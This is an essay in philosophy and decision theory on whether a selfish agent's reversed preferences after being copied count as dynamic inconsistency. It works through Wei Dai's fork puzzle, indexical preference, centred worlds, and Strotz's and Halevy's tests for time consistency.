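# Whether a copy's changed preferences after forking count as dynamic inconsistency

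## The copying case and the terms needed to judge it

In decision theory, an agent is dynamically inconsistent if it favours a plan but will later prefer not to follow it, and could have foreseen this. For instance, a man might set his alarm for six knowing that at six he will want to stay in bed. The usual examples concern someone who lives a single continuous life, but cases where one agent becomes several are harder.

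A fork is an event in which one agent becomes two or more. A successor is anyone who exists after the fork and continues the earlier agent, whether people would call that successor the original or a copy. The successors start with the same memories and dispositions. If the agent is selfish, it gives weight only to what happens to itself. Before the fork, it wants its successors to share, since it has a stake in all of them. After the fork, each successor wants everything for itself. The agent's preferences may have reversed in a way it could foresee, or it may have had one first-person preference all along, with the word "me" now referring to someone else.

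### One unit for me or two for the other

Wei Dai is the originator of updateless decision theory, on which an agent follows the policy that looks best from a standpoint before it has observed anything. In November 2011 Wei Dai set out a minimal version of the puzzle in the discussion under *Where do selfish values come from?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. An egoist is about to fork. Afterwards one successor, and only one, will choose between two options:

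- A: 1 unit of pleasure for itself
- B: 2 units of pleasure for the other successor

In the outcomes A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 2), the first number is the chooser's pleasure and the second is the other successor's.

Before the fork, the egoist prefers B because it regards both successors as its own future, and so compares a total of 1 unit under A with a total of 2 under B. Its reasons for regarding them this way need separate examination. Once the chooser knows its role, it prefers A, because it would feel 1 unit under A and nothing under B. The other successor also prefers B, as the egoist did, though it has no choice to make.

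| Who is ranking | Own stake in A | Own stake in B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The egoist, before the fork | 1 | 2 | B |
| The chooser, after the fork | 1 | 0 | A |
| The other successor, after the fork | 0 | 2 | B |

The particular numbers matter little. Suppose A gives the chooser *a* units of pleasure and B gives the other successor *b* units. The egoist and the chooser disagree whenever *b* > *a* > 0. If *a* > *b* > 0, the egoist agrees with the chooser, and the other successor disagrees. When *b* is larger, the egoist prefers B whether it adds up its successors' pleasures or treats itself as having an even chance of becoming either one. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the second method gives A an expected value of one half and B an expected value of 1.

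Very little else in the case changes. The egoist knows the payoffs before the fork, and the chooser faces the same payoffs after it. Neither successor has acquired a new taste. Only one of them acts, so neither can be generous in the hope that the other will reciprocate. Wei Dai inferred that the egoist would want to turn itself into some other kind of agent before the fork, which is a further, contestable claim. Wei Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, still listed the instability of such values among the field's open problems and, when a reader asked for an example, pointed back to the 2011 exchange.

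Wei Dai's egoist has a "perception-determined utility function", so what it values depends on its own stream of experience. The 2011 post also considers an agent whose values contain a detailed description of the agent itself, written in when it came into existence and never revised. If this second agent forks and the description fits both successors equally well, the chooser still counts the other's 2 units as a gain, picks B, and agrees with its earlier self. The conflict therefore depends on a form of self-concern that no fixed description of the agent captures.

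### Why a name cannot replace "I"

Such self-concern is an indexical preference, meaning one that its holder can state only with words such as "I" or "now", so what it favours depends on who holds it and when. A commenter on the 2011 post compared it to a file offset, a number in a computer's memory that marks a position in that computer's own files. The same number on another machine would lead to different data.

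Replacing "I" with the speaker's name can lose something needed to explain what the speaker does. The standard argument for this comes from the philosopher John Perry, in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and saw to his own cart only when he formed a new belief, which he would have put as "I am making a mess". The belief "John Perry is making a mess" explains his stopping only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which brings the indexical "I" back in. Replacing "I" with a description has the same problem, since he might have believed that the only bearded philosopher in the store was making a mess and kept looking for that philosopher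 without realising it was him.

"Now" works the same way. Perry's second example is a professor who has believed all along that a meeting starts at noon. He sits in his office and gets up only when he comes to believe that it starts now.

The same point applies to the fork. If the chooser takes option A, its desire for the chooser to have pleasure explains the act only if we assume it thought "I am the chooser". The egoist's old name is even less useful here than Perry's was in the supermarket, because both successors remember being called by it.

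The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) recounts another of Perry's examples, which is even closer to the situation of the two successors. A bear attacks a hiker, John, while another hiker, David, looks on. Both men believe that a bear is attacking John, and they agree about everything else that is happening, but John curls into a ball and David runs for help. The chooser and the other successor can likewise agree on who would get what under A and under B, and still want different options.

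These examples mostly concern belief, but *Selfless Desires* (Nolan 2005) gives one about desire. Two amnesiacs, D and E, wake up in identical hospital wards. Each learns that he is one of the two and that D faces hours of painful surgery, and each wants not to be D. In a sense they share a desire, but only E's is satisfied. This desire can't be that D not be D, because nothing could satisfy that.

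Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever do not accept that indexicals matter this much. In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), they hold that cases like Perry's give no reason to revise the ordinary theory of what beliefs are about. Perry replies in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) that many critics misread him. He says he never held that people need an inner word "I" to act, only that an indexical conveys, and so explains, something that another expression for the same object would not. He also observes that the same movement, reaching for the mug in front of one and drinking, nourishes whoever performs it. This observation applies to the copying case whichever side is right, because selfishness works the same way. Two successors with the same selfish disposition will work against each other, because the disposition leads each to favor itself.

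Perry draws here on the philosopher David Kaplan, who distinguished an indexical's *character* from its *content*. The character of "I" is the rule that, in any context, the word refers to whoever is speaking. Its content is the referent itself. When both successors say "Let the pleasure come to me", the sentence has the same character each time but different content, because "me" refers to a different successor.

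### Centred worlds

Decision theory usually represents what an agent wants by a utility function *u*(world), which assigns a number to each complete way things might be. No single function of this kind can represent a selfish agent's preferences both before and after it forks, because the world in which the chooser takes B must get the higher number for the agent before the fork and the lower number for the chooser.

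The philosopher David Lewis supplied the usual remedy, which he supported with a story about two gods. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows every fact about the world they inhabit, but neither knows which god he is. If that is possible, they lack something other than a fact about the world. Their knowledge is like a complete map without a "you are here" arrow. Lewis proposed adding the arrow by using centred worlds, which are possible worlds with a marked individual and, on the usual version, a marked time. The content of a first-person belief is then a set of centred worlds, so to believe that one throws manna is to place oneself among the manna-throwers. *Against Self-Location* (2024) contrasts someone inside the situation, who can pick herself out with "I", with an outside observer,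 who has to specify which centred world she occupies.

Preferences fit the same mould. Pruss (2015), in *Preference structures had by no possible agent*, defines a preference structure as a complete and transitive ranking of world-agent pairs. With a time added, *u*(world) becomes *u*(world, individual, time), and the six stakes in the table above are six values of one such function:

- *u*(A, egoist, before) = 1 and *u*(B, egoist, before) = 2
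- *u*(A, chooser, after) = 1 and *u*(B, chooser, after) = 0
- *u*(A, other, after) = 0 and *u*(B, other, after) = 2

A single rule generates all of them by adding up the pleasure of everyone who will continue the marked individual from the marked time on. The rule counts two people for the egoist before the fork and one for the chooser afterwards.

Writing the egoist's preference as a single function *u*(world, individual, time) does not prove that the preference is unchanged, because a function that takes time as an input can represent any shift. A diner might rank fish above lamb at noon and lamb above fish at one o'clock, for no reason. Her preferences also fit a single function, with different values for noon and one o'clock, yet her taste has changed. If the egoist differs from her, the difference must lie in the rule that determines the values and in whether that rule deserves to count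 as one preference.

Nolan points out that the method has trouble with desires about worlds that do not contain the person who has them. Someone who wishes never to have been born, for example, wants a world with nowhere to put the centre. Copying avoids this problem even if one thinks that the egoist ceases to exist at the fork, because the egoist existed before the fork in both of the worlds it compares, and Nolan grants that centred worlds can represent a wish about what happens after one ceases to exist.

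### A changed ranking and a faulty one

Two questions are easy to run together here. Has the ranking changed? And if it has, is the change a fault of rationality?

The answer to the first question depends on what the agent is ranking. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 2) describe the outcomes from the outside, giving each party's pleasure without using "I" or "now". Under that description, the preference reverses from B over A to A over B. If the outcomes are instead described from the inside, as "more pleasure for me" and "less pleasure for me", the egoist and the chooser both prefer more to less.

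Economists have faced a similar choice between descriptions. Amartya Sen imagined a garden party guest who would be delighted if the host gave him the most comfortable chair, but who won't rush to take it himself. Sen concluded that preferences depend on who does the choosing, so a theory should label the preference relation with the chooser. Ferrante (2008), in *"Chooser Dependant" Preferences, and Attitudes de se*, instead uses Lewis's framework to put the first person into the thing preferred. "I take the chair" and "Amartya Sen takes the chair" then become different objects of preference, even when Sen is the speaker. Applied to the fork, the two methods describe the same facts differently. Sen's gives one preference relation for the egoist and another for the chooser, which sounds like a change, while Ferrante's gives a single relation over first-person outcomes, which sounds like constancy.

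People often change their preferences without being at fault, as when a forecast of rain makes someone prefer the museum to the beach. Preferences can also be defective without changing, as when someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea every day for forty years. Differences between agents are not faults by themselves either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Centered Teleology* observes that egoism requires a distinct "better than" relation for each agent, since what is good for one may not be good for another. Two egoists who each want the last seat in the lifeboat disagree about which outcome is best, but neither has reasoned badly. The fork is hard to judge because the egoist and the chooser resemble two such people in some respects and one person on two successive days in others. Even applying the definition of dynamic inconsistency depends on whether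 they are the same agent, because the definition refers to an agent and *its* later preferences. The formal tests that economists use make the comparison more exact.

There are three competing views of the case. The first is that the selfish preference stays fixed and only its referent changes. Armstrong (2011) observes in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that selfish copies phrase their preferences identically, as "everything to me!", which can support this view, although Armstrong counts the preferences themselves as distinct. The second view is that the reversal is a real inconsistency. Vanessa Kosoy takes this view in the discussion of *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, where she calls an agent's failure to commit itself to caring about its copies "a failure of rationality". The third view accepts that the ranking changes but denies that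 this is a fault, because earlier and later selves owe each other no consistency.

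## The standard tests for dynamic inconsistency, applied to copying

The modern tests go back to Strotz (1955), who asked in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* whether a person will keep to his own plan. The person has a fixed stock of goods to consume over some period and works out today the best schedule for using it up, but he is free to reconsider at any later date. Strotz concluded that he generally won't keep to the schedule, even if everything, including his own desires, turns out as he expected.

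The reason lies in the weights he gives to future pleasures. Strotz let a weight depend on the calendar date, as when someone wants champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and also on how far off the pleasure is. Only the distance changes as time passes, and this can change the relative weight of two future dates. The relative weight never changes if each extra unit of delay reduces a pleasure's weight by the same proportion, so that a pleasure *d* units away has weight *k*^*d* for some constant *k*. Strotz called this "the harmony case". A person who discounts this way and divides his consumption between 1957 and 1958 will favour the same division in 1957 as he did in 1956.

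People with other discount functions will tend to abandon their plans, and Strotz called those who don't foresee this spendthrifts. A person who foresees it can bind themselves in advance or settle for the best plan they will actually follow. Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in the conflict itself, and thought a rational person needed only to take it into account.

The fork meets all of Strotz's conditions, since the egoist foresees both the payoffs and what the chooser will want. If the chooser departs from the plan, surprise can't explain it.

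Recent definitions stay close to his question. He and Zhou (2021), in *Who Are I*, call a problem time-inconsistent when the plan an agent finds best today may no longer be best for the same agent later. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, define this formally for a gambler deciding when to stop. Her preferences are time-inconsistent if, in a situation she could reach from both an earlier and a later decision point, the best plan made at the earlier point prescribes a different act from the best plan made at the later one.

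### Three conditions on dated preferences

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separated three requirements that are easy to confuse. Halevy considers payments (*x*, *t*), meaning an amount *x* at date *t*, and gives the decision maker a separate ranking for each date at which she might judge them. Let ≽ₜ mean "is at least as good as, judged at date *t*". The conditions must hold for all dates *t* and *s*, all amounts *x* and *y*, and all delays *m* and *n*:

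- **Stationarity:** (*x*, *t* + *m*) ≽ₜ (*y*, *t* + *n*) if and only if (*x*, *s* + *m*) ≽ₜ (*y*, *s* + *n*)
- **Time invariance:** (*x*, *t* + *m*) ≽ₜ (*y*, *t* + *n*) if and only if (*x*, *s* + *m*) ≽ₛ (*y*, *s* + *n*)
- **Time consistency:** (*x*, *t* + *m*) ≽ₜ (*y*, *t* + *n*) if and only if (*x*, *t* + *m*) ≽ₛ (*y*, *t* + *n*)

Stationarity shifts only the payment dates, while time consistency shifts only the date of judgement. Time invariance shifts both by the same amount, so the delay between judgement and each payment stays the same. Halevy states the conditions in terms of indifference but notes that weak preference would also work.

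Any two of these conditions imply the third. Suppose (*x*, *t* + *m*) ≽ₜ (*y*, *t* + *n*). Time invariance lets us shift both the judgement and the payments from date *t* to date *s*, which gives (*x*, *s* + *m*) ≽ₛ (*y*, *s* + *n*). Stationarity, applied at date *s*, lets us shift the payments back, which gives (*x*, *t* + *m*) ≽ₛ (*y*, *t* + *n*). This differs from the original preference only in the date of judgement, so time consistency holds. The other two proofs work the same way.

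Economists often tested only for stationarity, by asking people on a single day about near and distant rewards. Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, objects that a violation of stationarity is not itself a reversal, because a reversal requires judgements on two dates. For example, a woman may prefer $100 now to $120 in a week, but prefer to wait the extra week if both payments are a year away. When the year is up, she may still be willing to wait.

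Halevy asked students at the University of British Columbia to choose between $100 immediately and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, and to make the same kind of choice about payments four and five weeks away. Four weeks later, they chose again. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 41 satisfied all three conditions and 24 satisfied none. Another 25 satisfied only stationarity, 15 only time consistency and 12 only time invariance. Nobody could satisfy exactly two. A one-day test would have found no inconsistency in the 25 who satisfied only stationarity, but they later changed their choices. Some of them may have been short of cash on one of the two days. The 12 who satisfied only time invariance, the smallest group, are the closest match to the egoist, whose first-person rule seems to stay fixed while its ranking changes.

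### A hyperbolic discounter, day by day

Hyperbolic discounting is the usual example of time inconsistency. In one simple version, a pleasure's present value is its size divided by 1 + D, where D is the number of days until it arrives. Suppose someone who discounts this way can choose between 10 units of pleasure on one day and 15 the next.

| Day of judgement | Options | Value of the 10 | Value of the 15 | Prefers |
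|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 10 on day 0 or 15 on day 1 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Day 0 | 10 on day 10 or 15 on day 11 | 0.91 | 1.25 | 15 |
| Day 10 | 10 on day 10 or 15 on day 11 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |

Stationarity fails on day 0, because delaying both pleasures by ten days changes her ranking. Time consistency fails between day 0 and day 10, because she ranks the same two dated pleasures differently on the two days. Time invariance holds, because on both days she prefers 10 units now to 15 tomorrow, and on any day she would prefer 15 units in eleven days to 10 in ten.

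The switch comes on day 9, when the two rewards are equal in value. The 10 units are one day away and worth 10/2 = 5, while the 15 are two days away and worth 15/3 = 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes this as two discount curves crossing. The smaller reward's value rises steeply as it gets close and overtakes that of the larger one. Similarly, a person who means to save for retirement finds one more small indulgence irresistible each payday.

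Someone who discounts by a constant 10 per cent a day never switches. When the smaller pleasure is due, it is worth 10 to her and the later one is worth 15 × 0.9 = 13.5. On any earlier day, both values are lower by the same proportion, so her preference stays the same. She is impatient too, but she satisfies all three conditions.

A third person might share the hyperbolic discounter's ranking on day 0 and then keep to the plan. On day 10 she still measures delay from day 0, so she gives the two pleasures the same weights as before, 1/11 and 1/12, and still prefers the 15. Her preferences are time-consistent, but they violate time invariance, because on day 0 she preferred 10 at once to 15 the next day, and on day 10 she has the opposite preference.

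The usual charge against hyperbolic discounters thus depends heavily on time invariance. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, suggests that on its face time invariance just means that a person's basic centred preferences don't change. He adds that rationality hardly requires this, and he shows that even this innocent reading can mislead. Suppose you like a glass of wine now and then but not every day. You had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, but you will have some in nine days. You may want wine today and no wine in ten days. When the tenth day comes you still don't want any, so you never disagree with your earlier self, though you violate both stationarity and time invariance. Your preference about wine "today" appears to change because that description leaves out what you drank the day before.

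### Judging what remains as if it were a fresh start

The person who keeps her day-0 weights illustrates a more general point that He and Zhou attribute to *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989). Many discussions of time inconsistency rest on the unstated assumption that at each later date the agent applies her original preference model afresh to whatever remains of the problem. Decision theorists call this assumption consequentialism, which is unrelated to the moral theory of that name. *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* (Hill, 2020) defines a consequentialist decision maker as one who ignores the history in the decision tree, meaning the path that led to the present choice.

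He and Zhou illustrate the effect with an example from the economist Nicholas Barberis. A casino offers a gambler ten even bets of a dollar each, and she may stop at any time. Like many people, she overweights small probabilities of large gains. At the start, her chance of winning all ten bets is 1 in 1,024, which she overweights, so she plans to play the tenth bet if she wins the first nine. If she does win them, her chance of the top prize is now one half, which she does not overweight, and she may prefer to stop. Her preference changes because she applies her probability weighting afresh to the last bet. If she kept treating that bet as part of the original gamble, she would play it.

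Machina described people who adjust their later preferences so that they still want to follow their original plans. According to He and Zhou, there is little evidence about how people update their preferences, and one can always find *some* later preferences under which the original plan stays optimal. A harder question is whether any such preferences are of the same type as the original ones.

Calling the hyperbolic discounter dynamically inconsistent therefore assumes that her discounting rule stays the same and that she measures delays from the date of each choice. An observer who sees only her day-0 choices doesn't know whether either assumption is true.

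### Tests stated for plans

Philosophers often state the requirement for whole plans instead of dated rewards. Schwarz discusses several versions in another post, *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, where "CDT" is causal decision theory, on which agents judge an act by what it would bring about. He calls a plan *choosable* if it would be rational to pick it in a single decision among all the available plans. A plan is *implementable* if, at each point where the agent has to act, it would be rational to do what the plan prescribes. Two of his principles matter for copying:

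- **DC1:** if a plan is rationally choosable, then it is rationally implementable.
- **DC3:** if a plan is choosable at the start, then what remains of it is choosable at any later point, provided the agent has carried out the earlier parts.

Schwarz calls DC3 the most popular formulation in the literature but doubts that it should be. He sees little reason why attitudes to a plan should stay stable while someone carries it out if carrying it out would be irrational anyway. He thinks DC1 is the important formulation.

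He restricts these principles to ideally rational agents whose basic desires are stable and who learn nothing relevant about the world between choices. Even then, an agent can violate them without any change in what she wants. In his *Two Buttons* case, you decide whether to press one button and then whether to press another, and you are certain that a predictor has foreseen both decisions. If the predictor predicted that you would press only the first, you get $15 for pressing neither and $12 otherwise. If she predicted anything else, you get $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise.

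Suppose you may adopt a plan only if it is the best one assuming you will follow it, and you must choose the best plan that passes this test. The plan to press both buttons passes, because if the predictor expects it, it earns $10 and the alternatives earn nothing. Pressing only the first fails, because if the predictor expected that, pressing neither would earn $15 instead of $12. The other two plans also fail. So you plan to press both, and you press the first. You can no longer press neither, so stopping after the first button now passes the test, since every remaining option pays $12 if the predictor expected you to stop there. That is more than the $10 from pressing both, so you should now stop. You may no longer choose the rest of your original plan, so DC3 fails.

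This failure depends on the predictor and on a particular version of causal decision theory. Wei Dai's copying case has no predictor, and the chooser's act affects only the two pleasures. If the case violates DC1 or DC3, something else must explain the violation.

### From dates to evaluators

Strotz, Halevy, Machina and Schwarz did not state these tests for copies. The following extension does so by replacing the date of evaluation with the evaluator. Halevy compares rankings made at two dates, whereas the extended tests compare rankings made by two of three parties: the egoist before the fork, the chooser and the other successor.

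The formal framework already allows for this. Webb (2026), in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, studies collections of preferences with one ranking for each decision time. The notation does not specify whether such a collection belongs to successive holders of a government post or to one person with many successive selves, and Webb allows for both.

**Consistency between evaluators.** Two evaluators meet the counterpart of time consistency if they rank the same outcomes, described from the outside, in the same order. The egoist ranks (0, 2) above (1, 0) and the chooser ranks them in the opposite order, so the two are inconsistent. The egoist is consistent with the other successor, who also ranks (0, 2) first.

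A fork has to be tested along each branch, and here the branches give different answers. This can't happen in a single life, because a person on day 0 has only one later self on day 10. If A's pleasure were the larger one, the reversal would occur on the other branch instead. Strotz's planner can avoid conflict by discounting at a constant rate, but the egoist can't avoid it however it weighs its successors, so long as they are selfish and want different things.

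The pair (1, 0) gives the pleasure of both successors and leaves out nothing like the earlier glass of wine. So although the wine case raises the suspicion that the reversal comes from an incomplete description, here it does not. If anything is missing, it is which successor is "me", which an outside description is meant to leave out.

**Invariance between evaluators.** Time invariance defines each reward by its distance in time from the moment of judgement. The counterpart for copying defines each pleasure by its relation to the person judging. The egoist and the chooser both prefer whichever option gives more pleasure to those who will continue *me*, so by this test their preferences are the same.

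For the two successors, this result is as exact as Halevy's. Swapping their places turns the chooser's preference for 1 unit of its own over 2 for the other into the other successor's preference for 1 unit of its own over 2 for the chooser. Both successors are selfish, so each has the corresponding preference. The comparison between the egoist and either successor is less exact. Moving a date along a calendar leaves a person with one future, whereas the egoist has two successors and the chooser continues only as itself. No simple relabelling turns one situation into the other, so the claim that nothing has changed depends on treating "those who will continue me" as a single rule. The selfish rule is far more natural than one made up to fit the diner who switches from fish to lamb, but the test assumes this.

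**Stationarity for a single evaluator.** The counterpart of stationarity keeps the evaluator fixed and swaps which successor receives which amount. The egoist passes because it prefers 2 units for the other successor to 1 for the chooser, and would also prefer 2 for the chooser to 1 for the other. The chooser fails because it prefers 1 unit for itself to 2 for the other successor, but doesn't prefer 1 for the other to 2 for itself. To pass, it would have to be impartial between the two.

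Halevy's proof also applies to the two successors, because it relies only on shifting labels and shifting them back. Since the successors' preferences are invariant, they could agree about every outcome only if both were impartial. Selfish successors are not impartial, so they must disagree about some outcomes.

**The tests for plans.** If the egoist could settle in advance what the chooser will do, it would settle on B, so the plan "fork, then take B" is choosable. But when the time comes, the selfish chooser can rationally take only A, so the plan is not implementable and DC1 fails. DC3 fails too, because after the fork all that remains of the plan is "take B", which the chooser would not choose. The case is also dynamically inconsistent under Hu and Zhou's definition, since the best plan made before the fork prescribes B for the chooser's situation and the best plan made afterwards prescribes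 A. But their model follows one gambler along one path at a time, so applying it requires first picking out the chooser's branch. The other successor has no act to perform and still favours the plan.

It is less clear that the case falls within the scope Schwarz sets. He requires stable basic desires, which the agent has if its desires are first-person but lacks if they are about outcomes described from the outside. He also rules out new information between the choice points, but the chooser has learned that it is the chooser. A reader commenting on the post suggested excluding only unexpected information, which would allow the expected changes in a person's first-person beliefs as a decision unfolds. Schwarz welcomed the suggestion. The egoist expected that someone would come to think "I am the chooser", but whether it expected to learn this about *itself* depends on what happens to it at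 the fork.

The chooser takes A because it applies the selfish rule afresh, counting only those who will continue it from now on. Machina's point applies to this step. A chooser modelled on Machina's people would keep the weights the egoist used, 1 for each successor, and would take B. The reversal would disappear, and the plan would pass both DC1 and DC3. An agent behaves this way if its values contain a fixed description of itself that fits both successors.

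He and Zhou's question about type also applies to the fork. The preferences that would rescue the plan lead the chooser to give up its own pleasure for pleasure it will never feel. They are selfish only if the chooser can still count the other successor as itself. Whether people who discount hyperbolically apply their rule afresh is an open empirical question, but Wei Dai's egoist does so by stipulation, since its values depend on its own experience.

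### The assumption that there is one agent

All these tests compare an earlier evaluation with a later one and treat a mismatch as a problem for the agent who made both. He and Zhou's definition concerns "the same agent", Halevy's rankings all belong to one decision maker, and Schwarz's agent both chooses a plan and carries it out. In ordinary cases nobody needs to check that the agent is the same, since the woman who wanted 15 units on day 0 is the woman who takes 10 on day 10.

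Without the assumption that both rankings belong to one agent, the same mismatch is much weaker evidence that anyone's preferences changed. Suppose one minister prefers a bridge and her successor prefers a tunnel. Their rankings, ordered by date, violate time consistency, and the ministry may have reversed its policy, even though neither minister has changed her mind.

The assumption also affects the case for wanting consistency at all. Callender grounds time consistency in temporal neutrality, particularly the idea that a person's preferences shouldn't depend on which moment is "now". The counterpart for evaluators would be that preferences shouldn't depend on which person is "I". That amounts to impartiality between persons, which selfish agents reject by definition. David Brink, whom Callender quotes, states temporal neutrality as a claim about goods and harms "within a life", so extending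 it to the fork would require showing that the egoist and the chooser share a life in the relevant sense. The rival views of the case disagree about whether the chooser's partiality toward itself resembles the hyperbolic discounter's partiality toward the present. Some philosophers reject all such requirements across time, even for one person.

Strotz was not sure that he was dealing with one agent. He wrote that a man abandons yesterday's plan because today he is "a different person with a new discount function", and that an individual over time is "an infinity of individuals". He compared this to a family of brothers who each care about all of them, but to different degrees. The eldest decides each year how to divide the income from an estate. Every year the eldest dies and the next brother takes over, so the division changes although no brother has changed his mind. A head who knows this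 may tie up the estate in a trust, or favour now the brothers who will later lose out. Strotz meant the family as an analogy for one man's successive selves, but it fits forking more closely, because the agents after a fork are also distinct individuals who can disagree at the same moment.

Later economists turned the analogy into a method. He and Zhou's *Who Are I* describes how a person who foresees her own changes of mind, and can't bind herself, may treat her selves at different dates as players in a game. She then looks for a plan that no self would want to depart from, which the paper calls an intra-personal equilibrium. In the copying case, the players are the egoist and the chooser, and the payoffs are their stakes in A and B. Only the chooser moves, and it takes A. If the players are two people, game theorists call their disagreement a conflict of interest and don't fault either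 of them for it.

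## The view that one first-person preference stays fixed and only its referent moves

On this view, the egoist and the chooser are like two people who want the same prize. They have the same preference in that each wants to win, but they disagree about who should win. The agent has the same utility function, *u*(world, individual, time), before and after the fork. The fork changes only which individual is marked as "me" when someone uses the function to compare A with B.

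The function takes a centre, meaning a marked individual and time, and returns a ranking of whole worlds, which determines whether A or B is preferred. The egoist's centre yields B over A, and the chooser's yields A over B. "The agent's preference" could mean the rule that assigns rankings to centres, which stayed the same at the fork, or the ranking at one centre, which changed.

### The meaning of "I" as a rule

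Kaplan's account of indexicals in *Demonstratives* has the same two steps. It represents the character of an expression as a function from contexts to contents, and a content as a function from possible circumstances to whatever the expression picks out there. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals*, Mary says "I am a philosopher". The context determines that "I" refers to Mary, and "I" still refers to her when we ask about a world in which she went into mathematics instead.

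At the fork, the chooser compares a world where it takes A with a world where it takes B, and "me" refers to the chooser in both. It therefore can't count the 2 units under B as its own by making "me" refer to the successor who would enjoy them.

Kaplan imagines identical twins, Castor and Pollux, raised in conditions so alike that they are always in the same psychological state, with small corrections to their brains if they start to differ. Each sincerely says, "My brother was born before I was," but only Castor is right. Kaplan concludes that two people in the same cognitive state will almost inevitably disagree about something, and he extends the point to one person at different times. So a disagreement between the egoist and the chooser is not by itself evidence that anyone's mind has changed.

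Kaplan had to keep the twins from using their own names, because only one of them could sincerely say "I am Castor". A fork needs no such precaution, since both successors remember answering to the egoist's name. This gives the defender a good argument that the chooser's taste did not change at the fork. If it had, the other successor's taste would have changed in the same way, because both came out of the fork with the same dispositions. Yet the other successor still prefers B, as the egoist did, and would have taken A if their roles had been reversed. The difference between the two must therefore lie in their situations.

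Desires also fit the twin case better than beliefs do. Castor and Pollux can't both be right about who is older, and a birth certificate would correct one of them. The successors can't both get what they want, but neither has overlooked any fact.

Kaplan's reason for counting preferences by character rather than content comes from Perry, who held that the character under which people hold a belief explains and predicts what they do. Decision theory also tries to explain and predict choices. If we attribute the preference "let the pleasure come to me" to both successors, we correctly predict what either would do if given the choice. If we instead attribute to both "let the pleasure come to this one", where "this one" is the successor who happens to be choosing, we get the other successor's choice wrong.

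This account does not show that a selfish preference is reasonable. Kaplan leaves open whether there are metaphysical, epistemological or ethical reasons why he is especially important to himself. He compares this to the question of why the present is an especially important time.

*Self Matters*, by Guillot and O'Brien, takes up what Kaplan leaves open. In their main case, you are one of ten people in a drug trial. Nine took a placebo, and the scientists have just discovered that the tenth person's tablet is very likely to cause paralysis. You feel sorry for that person. Then you learn that it was you, and you feel dread. People usually care about a thing because of its properties, but your dread doesn't require you to have any property that the other nine lack. Likewise, the chooser doesn't have to think itself worthier than the other successor, or more like the egoist. It cares about whoever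 it thinks of as "me", so the object of its concern can change without any change in what the agent admires or enjoys.

Guillot and O'Brien are answering the philosopher Kieran Setiya, who doubts that thinking of someone as "me" gives a reason to care about her. In Setiya's view, knowing one person's beliefs without inference is no reason to put her first. Guillot and O'Brien reply that people also stand in a special practical relation to themselves. They argue that whatever I change directly when I act is me, and that someone indifferent to the state of the creature she acts through would hardly be an agent. If they are right, each successor has a reason to favor itself that it lacks for favoring the other. The selfish preference may have no such basis if Setiya is right, but it can still stay constant.

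### Two nationalists and a country that divides

Armstrong describes two nationalists from different countries who both believe "my country right or wrong". Their preferences are identical when stated with the word "my" but differ when the countries are named. Copies who want the greatest total welfare for everyone have the same preference under either phrasing. Selfish copies have the same preference only when it is stated with a first-person pronoun, and each wants the gain for herself.

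Armstrong's nationalists are two people from the start, so they resemble the two successors more than the egoist and the chooser. A country that divides is a closer analogy. In 1992 Prague and Bratislava were both in Czechoslovakia. If the government could have built either a factory with 1,000 jobs in Prague or one with 2,000 in Bratislava, a nationalist in each city who wanted whatever did most for "my country" would have chosen Bratislava. After the country split on 1 January 1993, the nationalist in Prague would choose the Prague factory, but it would be odd to say that her nationalism had changed overnight.

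Some patriots would have reacted differently. A woman in Prague might have gone on caring about Bratislava after the border went up, because she had loved the whole country all along and used "my country" only as a convenient name for it. She and the nationalist would have said the same thing in 1992, and their difference would have become clear only after the division. The defender's account of the fork fits an agent who cares about whoever "I" refers to. Wei Dai stipulates that his egoist is such an agent, but an ordinary person's selfishness may be partly an attachment to a particular life, which she could go on valuing even if she were no longer the one living it.

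Armstrong counts the preferences of selfish copies as distinct, even when the copies are one agent at different moments, because the copies disagree about which states of the world are better. But he does not fault them. Under his principle of consistency over time, an agent can commit herself to a future decision unless her future copy will have forgotten the commitment or will have different preferences. Selfish copies fall under the second exception. Armstrong and the defender therefore count preferences differently but agree that this principle gives no ground for faulting the chooser.

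Agents who use the same sentence may also follow different rules. Armstrong points out that "everything to me!" could express concern for whoever is physically continuous with the speaker or for whoever is psychologically continuous with her. He imagines a coin toss that creates one person on heads and two on tails, and a coupon that pays £1 on tails. An agent who is selfish in the physical sense would pay up to two thirds of a pound for the coupon, and one who is selfish in the psychological sense only half a pound. A defender of the fixed-preference view has to say which rule the egoist follows and show that the chooser follows the same one.

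### Wanting to win

Anna and Boris are playing chess, and Anna has the white pieces. Each wants to win, so Anna hopes that White wins and Boris hopes that Black does. They have the same desire when it is described as "let me win", but they want opposite results, and neither is inconsistent. The two successors are related in the same way after the fork.

Dynamic inconsistency requires an earlier and a later ranking, so suppose Anna plays White today and Black tomorrow. Today she hopes White wins, and tomorrow she will hope Black wins. Her ranking of the colours reverses, but she has not changed her mind about anything.

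This helps the defender less than it might seem to, because "White wins" doesn't specify which game. Tomorrow, Anna will still be glad that White won today, so her ranking of the possible results of today's game doesn't change. Her case is like Schwarz's glass of wine. The fork is different because the outside description is already complete.

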